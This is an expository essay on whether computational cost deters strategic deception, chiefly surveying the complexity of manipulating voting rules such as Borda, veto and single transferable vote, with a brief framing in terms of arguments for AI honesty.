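# Whether limited computation keeps agents honest

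## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A computational-cost argument is a case for trusting an agent because finding or carrying out a profitable deception would take more computation than the deception is worth. The agent may be a voter, a bidder in an auction, a player in a repeated game or an AI system. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) introduced the idea to the study of elections, proposing that computational difficulty might protect a vote from insincere voters. Some arguments for the safety of AI systems similarly rest on the idea that a model will tell the truth if it cannot construct a successful lie or if the lie is not worth the effort.

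The argument comes down to an inequality. Let G be the gain an agent expects from deceiving, compared with acting honestly and after allowing for the risk of detection. Let F be the cost of finding the deception, and K the cost of keeping it up, for instance by remembering which story went to whom. The agent stays honest when

G < F + K

A small election adapted from Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* shows how easily this can fail. Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c by plurality, so each votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidate a wins any tie it is part of. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a-b-c, voter 2 ranks them b-a-c, and voter 3 ranks them c-b-a. If all three vote sincerely, each candidate gets one vote and a, whom voter 3 likes least, wins the tie. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

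G is the value to voter 3 of getting her second choice instead of her last. F is close to zero, since she has only three possible votes and can work out the result of each in her head. K is zero, because nobody questions her about her vote. She does need to know, or strongly suspect, how the other two will vote, and in a real election her not knowing may protect the result. But an argument based on computational cost has to hold even when she has that information. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, explain that researchers usually assume the dishonest voter knows all the other votes because, if cheating is hard even then, it should also be hard in more realistic conditions.

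Anyone who relies on the inequality is relying on five premises:

1. The search is hard in the cases that actually arise. A few contrived hard cases protect nobody.
2. Good approximations are hard too. An agent seldom needs the best possible lie, and one that captures most of the gain will usually do.
3. No one else can supply the answer. If the agent can buy or copy a ready-made deception, F drops to the price of the copy, however long the original search took.
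4. Honest conduct is cheap. A bidder may have to do a lot of work to find out what an item is worth to her before she can report it truthfully. Whatever work a lie would save her counts as part of G.
5. The gain is small enough. A cost that deters cheating in a club election may not deter it in a national one.

In voting, K is close to zero, so the argument depends entirely on F. In conversation, a lie has to survive later questions, so K may well be larger than F.

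### Deception, error and broken promises

Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same definition in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. Their example is the pool shark, who plays badly until an opponent agrees to play for money. They do not count randomness as deception. A player who announces that she will choose between two moves by flipping a coin, and then does so, hides her next move but does not mislead anyone about how she plays.

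The word "because" in the definition separates deception from error. A forecaster who sincerely predicts sunshine on a day when it rains has caused a false belief, but the falsehood did not benefit her and she would rather have avoided it. This distinction matters for the inequality because tighter limits on computation can reduce deception while making errors more common.

Breaking a promise need not involve deception. A borrower who means to repay, and later decides to keep the money, deceived nobody when she made the promise. If she never meant to repay, the promise was deceptive. Going back on one's word usually takes no search, so F is small, and the inequality gives little protection unless it is hard to recognize when defaulting would be profitable.

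Much of the theory concerns manipulation, which means reporting false preferences to a voting rule or market to get a better outcome. Conitzer and Walsh use the word as a technical term and concede that strategic voting may not be manipulative in the ordinary sense. Voter 3 gained from the way the votes were counted without having to fool anyone, and she would have gained just as much if she had told the other two voters what she was doing. Theorems about manipulation therefore bear on deception only by analogy. In both cases an agent searches for a false report that will benefit it, but a voting rule is fixed and public, while a person being lied to may be suspicious or hard to predict.

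### Why voting theorists turned to complexity

A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever gain by a false report. Under such a rule G is never positive, and nobody needs a computational barrier. The trouble is that acceptable strategy-proof voting rules hardly exist. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick a single winner, without using chance, from three or more alternatives, when voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

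- It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favourite always wins.
- It is imposing: at least one alternative cannot win, whatever the votes.
- It is manipulable: for some set of preferences, at least one voter gains by misreporting hers.

Few electorates would accept a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, which leaves manipulability.

Insincere voting can do real damage when many voters try it at once. Faliszewski and Procaccia give an example with 209 voters and three options, B, L and U, under a rule that gives two points to a voter's first choice and one to the second. On sincere votes, B gets 307 points, L gets 306 and U gets 14. But if the supporters of B and of L all rank their main rival last, U gets 216 points, L 208 and B 203, so U wins even though 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

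Conitzer and Walsh describe several ways around the theorem that don't involve computation. If the alternatives lie along a line, as tax rates do, and every voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from her favourite on either side, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof. But a designer cannot make voters' preferences fit that pattern. Lotteries do not help much either, because Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategy-proof lottery must choose at random among rules in which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two alternatives can win.

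Computational complexity offered another way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which establishes that a profitable false vote exists in some situations but gives no method for finding one. Bartholdi and colleagues exhibited a voting rule under which officials can compute the winner quickly, but a dishonest voter must solve a problem in a class that computer scientists believe is intractable. Faliszewski and Procaccia add that the question is pressing for software agents, which have the patience and computing power to analyse an election and no moral scruples about doing so. This is a good reason to want a barrier to manipulation, but also to doubt a computational one, because the agents it most needs to stop are the best equipped to overcome it.

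Economists who design auctions and markets had a separate reason to think that getting people to be honest need not worsen outcomes. According to their revelation principle, in its classical form, for any mechanism that produces good outcomes in equilibrium, there is another that produces the same outcomes by asking people for their preferences directly, and in which nobody has an incentive to lie. In the original mechanism, each participant has an equilibrium strategy, which is a plan for what to do given her preferences. The new mechanism asks for her preferences and carries out that plan for her. Lying to it would have the same effect as following a different plan in the original mechanism, which would not benefit her in equilibrium.

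The strength of the guarantee depends on the original equilibrium. If each participant's plan was best whatever the others did, the new mechanism is strategy-proof. If the plans formed only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each was best on average, given the probabilities of other people's preferences. Honesty is then also best only on average, and a participant who happened to know the others' reports might do better by lying.

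The revelation principle is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The principle converts a mechanism that already works into an honest one, and the theorem implies that unrestricted voting has no acceptable strategy-proof mechanism to convert, even an indirect one. The principle also assumes that participants could work out their equilibrium strategies in the original mechanism. When they cannot, as Conitzer and Walsh note, a mechanism that is not truthful sometimes does better than any truthful one.

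### P, NP and worst-case hardness

Complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. If a method takes n² steps, a problem of size 1,000 takes a million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, no computer could solve the same problem before the stars burn out. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares this gap between reasonable and unreasonable growth to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Theorists generally call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

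P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer, as with Sudoku. Manipulating an election is typically in NP as well, because anyone who has a proposed false vote can run the count and see whether it works. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

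Whether P equals NP is still an open question in December 2026, though most computer scientists believe that the two differ, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that one central NP-complete problem, deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, needs fully exponential time. So an NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method gives nothing new for other well-known NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman. It also changes nothing in practice, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula small enough to fit in any computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

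In November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs do not settle whether P ≠ NP, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), and Fortnow does not expect to see that question settled in his lifetime. But Aaronson wrote the same month that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Knowing whether P equals NP would not by itself settle whether limited computation keeps agents honest. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing software handles the problems people care about well. The second possibility is a problem for an argument from limited computation. NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, which means that if P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance, but the hard instances could still be rare or common. The argument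 depends on something closer to typical-case hardness, meaning difficulty on most instances drawn from a stated distribution.

Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate the gap with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The problem is NP-complete, but one method solves it quickly when the numbers are not too large, and another gets as close to an even split as anyone likes, though closer splits take longer. The problem is easy in a large majority of practical settings, so a voter whose manipulation problem resembled partition could usually solve it.

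The size of the election also matters, because NP-hardness concerns how hard a problem becomes as it grows. Under a rule that asks for a full ranking, a voter has six possible ballots with three candidates and about 3.6 million with ten. A laptop can try them all, even if manipulation under that rule is NP-hard.

### A limit on computation or a price on it

Limited computation can stop an agent from deceiving in two ways. The first is a hard limit on steps or memory. A deception that needs more is out of reach however much the agent would gain from it, so G drops out of the inequality and the only question is whether the search fits within the limit. The second is a deduction from the agent's payoff for the computation it uses. The agent can then use as much computation as it likes, and a large enough G will always outweigh the deduction.

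The same search can be impossible for one agent and only expensive for another. With twenty candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Suppose that no method is faster than trying them one by one, and that a computer can test a billion a second. A voter with one computer would need 77 years to test them all, so she could not finish before an election next week. A campaign that can rent ten thousand computers would finish in under three days, and would only have to decide whether winning is worth the rent.

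More computing power therefore weakens the two kinds of protection differently. A limit on computing gives full protection until the agent can complete the search, and then gives none, even when the gain from lying is small. As the price of computing falls, it first stops deterring agents where the stakes are highest. A price slightly too low to deter anyone may be worse than no barrier, because the agents lie anyway and pay for the search as well. Conitzer and Walsh count such wasted effort among the harms of manipulation, because everyone would be better off if nobody made it, even though each voter does better by making it.

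A designer who can make the problem bigger has a great advantage over a campaign that adds computers, provided the search really does grow as fast as the number of rankings. Going from twenty candidates to twenty-three multiplies that number by 10,626, enough to offset the campaign's ten thousand computers. But the people who run an election usually can't choose how many candidates stand.

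## Voting rules that are hard to manipulate in the worst case

In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues restated strategic voting as a computational problem. Given the candidates, the candidate p that the manipulator wants to elect, and all the other voters' ballots, can the manipulator cast a ballot that makes p win? They called a voting rule easy to manipulate if some algorithm answers this question correctly for every possible input in polynomial time.

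The question leaves out how the manipulator ranks the other candidates, but she can still use it to find the best result she can get. If p cannot win, she can check whether her second choice can, then her third, and so on, until she finds a candidate who can.

### A greedy method that beats most familiar rules

Bartholdi and colleagues gave a method that fills in the ballot from the top and never goes back to change an entry:

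1. Put p in first place.
2. For the next place down, look for a remaining candidate who can stand there without stopping p from winning. If there is one, write it in.
3. If there is none, stop and report that p cannot win. Otherwise repeat step 2 until the ballot is full.

Under the Borda rule with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the first candidate, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. In this example, five voters have already given *p* 8 points, *a* 9, *b* 7 and *c* 6. The sixth voter's true ranking is *p*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and *a* wins any tie that includes it. If she votes sincerely, *p* and *a* tie at 11 points, so *a* wins.

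The greedy method puts p first, which brings p to 11. It tries a in second place, but a would also reach 11 and win the tie. It then tries b, who would have only 9, and writes b in. In third place c would have 7, so c goes there and a comes last. The ballot p-b-c-a elects p with 11 points, against 9 for a, 9 for b and 7 for c. (The method would also have accepted a in third place, where a reaches only 10.)

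The method always finds a winning ballot, if one exists, under any voting rule that meets two conditions. First, the rule must give each candidate a score and elect the candidate with the highest score. Second, a candidate's score must not fall when a voter changes her ballot, as long as the candidate still ranks above everyone it ranked above before. A candidate's score therefore depends on who ranks below it on her ballot but not on their order, so the manipulator can carry out step 2 before filling in the lower part of the ballot.

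The method always finds a ballot that elects p if one exists. Suppose instead that it gets stuck even though some ballot, P, would elect p. Let u be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on P. If the method placed u next, u would rank above only the other unplaced candidates, all of whom it also ranks above on P, so its score would be no higher than on P. The score of p, at the top, would be no lower than on P. Since u did not stop p from winning on P, it would not do so here either. The method could therefore place u, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

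Plurality and Borda meet both conditions. So do maximin, which scores a candidate by its support in its worst head-to-head contest, and Copeland's rule, which scores a candidate by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. Mixing such rules does not make manipulation hard. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that a rule adding a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two-sevenths of the maximin score is still easy to manipulate. The search takes at most m² score calculations for m candidates, or 400 for twenty candidates, so a huge number of possible rankings is no evidence that a profitable one is hard to find.

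### Rules that defeat a single voter

The first hard case was second-order Copeland, a rule that came from chess federations. It breaks ties between candidates with equal Copeland scores by adding up the scores of the opponents each one defeated. This makes the order of candidates far down the ballot matter. Ranking x above y may give x a win over y, which raises x's score and so helps every candidate who has beaten x, including rivals of p, the manipulator's preferred candidate. The manipulator therefore can't judge a ballot that is only partly filled in.

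That shows only that one method fails. To show that every fast method fails (if P ≠ NP), Bartholdi and colleagues used a reduction, which quickly translates each instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. Their hard problem is a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a statement such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

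In the corresponding election, each clause is a candidate, and each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false". The other voters' ballots settle every head-to-head contest by two votes, except that the two candidates for each variable tie. The manipulator's ballot therefore decides only those n contests. p ties with every clause candidate on the Copeland score and leads each of them by three points on the tie-break. Each clause candidate has beaten the three candidates that stand for its conditions, and it catches up with p only if all three win their remaining contests. If the loser of each contest is taken as the variable's value, p stays ahead of a clause candidate exactly when at least one of the clause's conditions holds, and p wins outright exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. With 30 variables, the manipulator can settle the contests in about a billion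 ways.

The single transferable vote is much better known. Voters rank the candidates, and each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate. The greedy method can fail under this rule. Suppose six voters rank p first, five vote b-p-a and five vote a-b-p. A seventeenth voter also prefers p, and the rule eliminates a if a and b tie for last place. If she ranks p first, a and b tie on five, a is eliminated, its ballots transfer to b, and b beats p by 10 to 7. If she votes a-p-b instead, b is eliminated, its ballots transfer to p, and p beats a by 11 to 6. She can elect p only by ranking another candidate above p, so if she used the greedy method she would wrongly conclude that p could not win.

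Under the single transferable vote, a large field of candidates can be eliminated in many different orders, and a change in an early round can alter all the later rounds. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating this rule is NP-hard for a single voter, even when the election fills only one seat.

### Borda and the problem of coordinating

A single voter can efficiently find a way to manipulate Borda whenever one exists, but two voters working together may have trouble. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which two voters want p to win. The scores so far are 3 for a, 4 for b, 5 for c and 0 for p, and p wins ties. The natural first ballot puts p on top and the rivals in reverse order of strength, p-a-b-c, which brings a, b and c to 5 points each and p to 3. The second ballot can raise p only to 6, and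 it must give one rival 2 points, for a total of 7. The pair could have elected p by voting p-b-a-c and p-a-c-b, which leaves all four candidates tied on 6.

Davies and colleagues proved that finding such a pair of ballots is NP-hard. In the elections they construct, both manipulators must put p first, a harmless candidate second and p's most dangerous rival last. Each manipulator then has the scores 1 to n left to give to the other n candidates. Candidate i can receive at most Xᵢ more points without overtaking p, and the Xᵢ add up to exactly the number of points the two manipulators have left to give. Each candidate i must therefore receive exactly Xᵢ points, so the manipulators have to find two orderings of the numbers 1 to n whose sums, position by position, are X₁, X₂ and so on. This problem is known to be NP-complete, even when the numbers involved are small.

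Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, independently proved the same result and showed that it holds even with only three honest voters. But their construction needs a very large number of candidates. It starts from the problem of dividing numbers into groups of three with equal sums. By their formulas, six numbers between 11 and 19, which are easy to group by hand, become an election in which p has 240 rivals. Limiting the honest voters to three requires about 307,000 more candidates as padding.

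The hardness result also applies only to the smallest coalition that can succeed. Davies and colleagues cite a proof that the simple reverse-order method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. A coalition that can recruit one extra member can therefore use this method instead of solving the hard problem.

### From Partition to a weighted veto

All the single-voter results above assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit, but most elections have few candidates. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm show in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that manipulation can still be hard with few candidates if votes are weighted, as they are at shareholder meetings and in parliaments where each party votes as a block. Their reduction for the veto rule is short enough to give in full.

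Under the veto rule, each voter vetoes one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. A vote of weight 8 counts as eight vetoes. The hard problem is Partition, the equal-sums problem described earlier. Its whole numbers k₁, k₂, … add up to 2K, so each group must add up to K.

A Partition problem can be translated into an election with three candidates, a, b and p. Honest voters with a total weight of 2K − 1 all veto p. A coalition that wants p to win has one member for each number kᵢ, with a vote of weight 2kᵢ, so the coalition's total weight is 4K.

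If the numbers split evenly, the members whose numbers form one half can veto a, and the rest can veto b. Each half has weight 2K, so a and b get 2K vetoes each, while p has 2K − 1 and wins.

Now suppose the coalition can make p win. Since p has at least 2K − 1 vetoes, a and b must each have at least that many, all from the coalition. Every coalition weight is even, so the totals against a and b are also even and must each be at least 2K. The coalition's total weight is only 4K, so each total is exactly 2K. Halving the weights gives two groups of numbers that each add up to K, which solves the Partition problem.

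If the numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then K is 10 and p starts with 19 vetoes. The members with weights 8 and 12 veto a, and those with weights 4, 6 and 10 veto b. Each rival then has 20 vetoes, so p wins with 19. If the numbers are 3, 3, 3 and 5, then K is 7 and p starts with 13 vetoes. No group of these numbers adds up to 7. The closest split gives one rival 12 vetoes and the other 16, so the rival with 12 wins.

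A fast method for manipulating every weighted veto election would thus solve every Partition problem fast. But when the weights are small, the shortcut for Partition works here too. A coalition can go through its members one at a time and keep a list of every total weight that some group of them could reach. If 50 members have a combined weight of 1,000, the list never exceeds 1,001 entries and the job takes about 50,000 steps, although there are about 10¹⁵ ways to divide the members into two groups. The computation would be easy for parties with a few hundred seats between them. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh 2009) shows that the manipulation problem can also be translated into Partition, so a coalition can use existing Partition software to solve it.

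### What information, coalitions and weights each contribute

Knowing the other ballots can only help a manipulator, so the hardness does not come from assuming full information. Uncertainty about those ballots can make an easy manipulation problem hard. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang replace each member of a weighted coalition with a voter who picks a ballot at random. A candidate p then has a nonzero chance of winning exactly when some combination of the coalition's ballots would elect p, so deciding whether p has any chance is as hard as the coalition's problem. They extend this result to a single manipulator with an unweighted vote, provided that the other voters' ballots may be correlated.

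Coalitions matter partly because one vote seldom changes the result of a large election. Their members must also coordinate their ballots, which is what makes Borda hard to manipulate. With few candidates, however, coordination is not an obstacle if all members' votes have equal weight. Conitzer and Sandholm observed in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that the result then depends only on how many members cast each ballot, not on which members cast it. Ten members voting on three candidates can assign their ballots in about 60 million ways, but only 3,003 of these differ in their effect. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of cases to check grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition.

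Weights remove this shortcut, because a member with weight 12 is not interchangeable with one of weight 4. Manipulation then becomes NP-hard with as few as three candidates under every rule that awards fixed points by position, except plurality. The table combines results from Conitzer and colleagues and from Conitzer and Walsh, all of which assume that the manipulators know the other ballots.

| Rule | One voter, any number of candidates | Candidates needed before a weighted coalition's problem is NP-hard |
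|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Never hard |
| Borda | Easy | 3 |
| Veto | Easy | 3 |
| Copeland | Easy | 4 |
| Maximin | Easy | 4 |
| Single transferable vote | NP-hard | 3 |

These results concern electing a chosen candidate, and blocking one is often much easier. Under Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin, a coalition that wants to block candidate h can try each other candidate in turn, checking whether h still wins when every member ranks that candidate first and h last. Conitzer and colleagues proved that if the coalition can block h at all, one of these attempts will work, even when votes are weighted. Under these four rules, then, computational difficulty doesn't stop a coalition that only wants to avoid the worst outcome. Under the single transferable vote, blocking is NP-hard for a weighted coalition, even in an election with only three candidates.

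### What the barrier was meant to protect

In their original claim, Bartholdi and colleagues accepted that voters could manipulate second-order Copeland in principle. They argued only that a voter might be unable to do so in practice, even if she knew everyone else's preferences.

Later authors put the claim more strongly. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed complexity as a desirable property of a voting rule, arguing that if manipulating is too complex, voters "will not be able to do so". *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) described the aim as making manipulation "exorbitantly expensive, computationally", which suggests that voters could still manipulate with enough computation. NP-hardness does not establish that manipulating any particular election is impossible, or even that it takes much computation.

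Designers can also modify a voting rule to make manipulation computationally hard. Conitzer and colleagues report that adding one preliminary round of head-to-head contests between candidates makes many common rules NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, and harder still if officials pair the candidates only after the votes are in. These results again assume an unlimited number of candidates.

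Bartholdi and colleagues raised most of the obvious objections themselves. They compared their aim to cryptography, where a code should be dependably hard to break, but admitted that they had proved hardness only in the worst case. They did not think complexity theory could prove anything stronger. They also granted that real elections might be small enough for exhaustive search, or that people's preferences might follow patterns that make manipulation easy to spot.

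Bartholdi and colleagues defended their approach by noting that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too, since it proves that manipulable elections exist without showing how common they are. That is enough to establish that a rule is not strategy-proof, but proving that some elections are hard to manipulate doesn't show that the rest are. They also conceded that good shortcuts for manipulators would "weaken any practical import" of their idea, and said it would be very interesting to find some.

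## Why worst-case hardness seldom stops a manipulating voter

The hardness proofs for a single voter give no protection when there are few candidates, because the voter can try every possible ballot. With five candidates there are 120 possible rankings, so a voter who knows the other ballots can run the count once for each ranking and keep the one with the best result. Under approval voting, where voters mark the candidates they approve of, five candidates allow only 32 ballots.

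This objection is the hardest to answer because it rests on arithmetic and holds however the other people vote. It stops applying somewhere above a dozen candidates, when there are billions of possible rankings and a manipulator needs a better method than trying them all. She often has such a method for the voting rules with hardness proofs.

### Searching larger elections

For the single transferable vote, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang found an algorithm that searches for a winning ballot by following the count round by round. In each round, it works out which candidate would be eliminated without the manipulator's vote, and which would be eliminated if she supported that candidate. If the answer is the same, her vote makes no difference in that round and the count moves on. If the answers differ, the search splits into two branches, one in which she lets the weakest candidate be eliminated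 and one in which she saves that candidate. Saving a candidate commits her vote to that candidate until the candidate is eliminated, so the search cannot split again before then.

Because of that restriction, each additional candidate multiplies the number of branches by only about 1.62, even in the worst case. Twenty candidates give about 15,500 branches, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Adding three more candidates multiplies the number of rankings by 10,626 but the number of branches by only about four.

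Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) shortened the search further, for instance by abandoning a branch as soon as the manipulator's candidate is eliminated. With 64 voters ranking 64 candidates at random, a desktop computer took three seconds on average to find a ballot that would elect that candidate or prove that none existed. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, it took just under three minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the original method.

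The worst case for 128 candidates is more than 10²⁶ branches, but Walsh's searches averaged about 159,000 steps. When he held the number of voters fixed, the work grew by about 0.8% per candidate. When voters and candidates increased together, it grew faster, and his averages for 64 and 128 candidates imply about 8% per candidate. That is still exponential growth, so the method would take too long in a large enough election. But the long searches occurred in elections with many voters and many candidates, where a single voter had very little chance of changing the result.

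The search was even easier when votes resembled one another. Walsh also tested two sets of real rankings, one from ten teams of scientists choosing among 32 trajectories for a NASA Mariner spacecraft and one from a university hiring committee. He again found manipulation easy, although he had to resample the ballots and duplicate candidates to create larger elections. In almost all of the millions of elections he tested, it was easy to determine whether a voter could manipulate the result. Walsh conjectures in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) that the same is true of any election with up to a hundred voters and candidates, and few people could rank more than a hundred candidates.

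Weighted coalitions can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates, so they need a separate test. In his study of the veto rule, Walsh let n voters veto one of three candidates at random, with random weights, and asked whether a coalition of c further voters could elect a chosen candidate. He generated 10,000 elections for each setting. The coalition's chance of success closely followed the formula

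1 − ⅔e^(−c/√n)

With 100 other voters, a coalition of ten succeeds about 75% of the time. For every election, software for the Partition problem needed very little search to determine whether the coalition could succeed, even when the coalition was only just large enough to affect the result.

Walsh did find hard elections when he looked for them. He called an election "hung" if all the other voters veto the coalition's candidate and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. The coalition must then split its veto weight exactly in half between the two rivals, much as in the elections that the hardness proof constructs. The search became long when the largest weight had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members, which for twenty members means weights up to about a million. Shareholdings can easily be that large. But the problem became easy again when Walsh let one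 of the other voters, with a weight similar to a coalition member's, choose at random. If that voter vetoes a rival, for example, a roughly even split is enough.

### Shortcuts that usually work

Experiments cover only the elections that researchers choose to generate. *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) instead proves that a simple shortcut, the reverse-order method, usually works for weighted coalitions under Borda, veto and similar rules. Each coalition member in turn ranks the preferred candidate first and the rivals in reverse order of their latest totals. The method can miss a winning combination of ballots, but it never reports success without finding one.

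The theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates and a coalition that knows every rival's score. The members' weights are random, and the rivals' scores are spread evenly over a range in which the coalition would always fail if its members all voted the same way. The method can go wrong only if the combined score of some group of rivals falls within a narrow window. The window's width stays fixed, while the range of possible scores widens as the coalition grows. With two rivals, the chance of an error is at most about 4/c for a coalition of c members, or 4% for a hundred members.

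Procaccia and Rosenschein called this a junta distribution, because a few hard elections are meant to represent all the others. It has to satisfy several conditions, including that the problem stays NP-hard and that the answer is not almost always yes or almost always no. They hoped that a method which works on a junta distribution would also work on most other plausible ones, but they did not prove it. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* gives a construction indicating that the three core conditions are too weak to ensure this. It also objects to the term "average-case complexity", because the theorem concerns how often a fast method is right, not how long an always-correct method takes on average. The second objection does little to reassure an election's designer, because a method that is usually right is enough for a manipulator.

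Procaccia and Rosenschein also showed that the reverse-order method nearly always gives the right answer when the other votes are uniformly random, unless the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of other voters. Random votes typically leave gaps of about that size between the candidates' totals. With 10,000 other voters, a coalition of five can almost never change the result, and a coalition of 1,000 can nearly always get its way with the reverse-order method, so only coalitions of around a hundred are in doubt. Walsh reports that Xia and Conitzer extended this pattern to many other rules, including the single transferable vote, Copeland and maximin.

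In 2006, as Faliszewski and Procaccia explain, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that an election is easy to manipulate if it meets two conditions. The first is that exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the coalition votes. The second, weak monotonicity, means roughly that if a candidate can win at all, a coalition that ranks it first and a rival last will keep that rival from winning. So if only p and q can win, the coalition can make p win by ranking p first and q last. Most familiar voting rules meet the monotonicity condition. The evidence for the two-candidate condition came from simulations of only certain distributions of votes and small numbers of candidates.

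### Why guessing can work

These shortcuts suit particular rules, but several quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem are broader evidence against finding a reasonable rule that is usually hard to manipulate, at least when each voter independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Under that assumption, they put a lower limit on how common manipulable elections are.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved the first of these theorems, which was announced in 2008. By itself, the theorem has no bearing on computational difficulty, since a voter with three candidates can try all six rankings. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covered four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite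 theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that condition.

Neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat candidates alike, is restrictive. If two voters disagree about two candidates, a rule that treats the voters alike has to break the tie in favour of a particular candidate, so it cannot be neutral. Some ballots also include candidates who cannot win, and 828 people voted for a dead candidate in New York's 2010 State Senate elections.

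Isaksson and colleagues give a geometric proof. They treat every possible set of ballots as a point and join two points if they differ in one voter's ballot. The voting rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. If the rule is far from being a dictatorship, at least three regions must meet in many places. The original theorem applies to the sets of ballots around each such place, so at least one of those sets must be open to manipulation.

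The table gives lower limits, for n voters and m candidates, on the chance that a random change to a random voter's ballot gives that voter a better result. C is a constant, and ε measures how far the voting rule is from being a dictatorship or, in Mossel and Rácz's theorem, from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. A rule has ε = 0.1 if turning it into such a rule would mean changing the winner in a tenth of all possible elections.

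| Theorem | Candidates | Rules covered | Random change | Chance of success, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Neutral | A new ranking | Cε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Neutral | Shuffling four neighbouring candidates | ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | All | Shuffling four neighbouring candidates | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷) |

Friedgut and colleagues also proved a weaker bound, Cε⁶/n with a much smaller constant, for rules that are not neutral.

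These limits shrink as fixed powers of n and m, whereas the number of possible rankings grows much faster. Random trial is therefore efficient in the theoretical sense. It also takes little skill, because the voter only needs to run the count. With twenty candidates, a block of four adjacent candidates in her ranking can start in 17 places and be ordered in 24 ways, so she can test every such shuffle with at most 408 counts.

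The guaranteed chance of success is still tiny. For ten voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1, the formula of Isaksson and colleagues gives about 2 in 10³⁹. Mossel and Rácz acknowledge that their own bounds are far from exact and that they did not try to improve them. The theorems show that no reasonable rule can make manipulable elections exponentially rare, but not that guessing is practical in an election of ordinary size.

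For very small elections, calculating the odds directly gives a much better estimate. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) examined elections with five voters and three to five candidates in which one voter could gain by casting a false ballot. A random ballot gave her a better result 22% of the time, averaged over five voting rules. The figure was 13% under Borda and 30% under the single transferable vote, which was the easiest of the five to manipulate by guessing even though it is the rule with the hardness proof.

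The assumption of uniformly random votes leaves the defenders some room. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution, because one could always choose a distribution that includes only elections nobody can manipulate. Real votes are also far from uniform. But the patterns in them may help the manipulator. When voters' preferences follow a single line, as they might on tax rates, a weighted coalition can efficiently manipulate the veto rule, though the single transferable vote stays NP-hard, according to Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*

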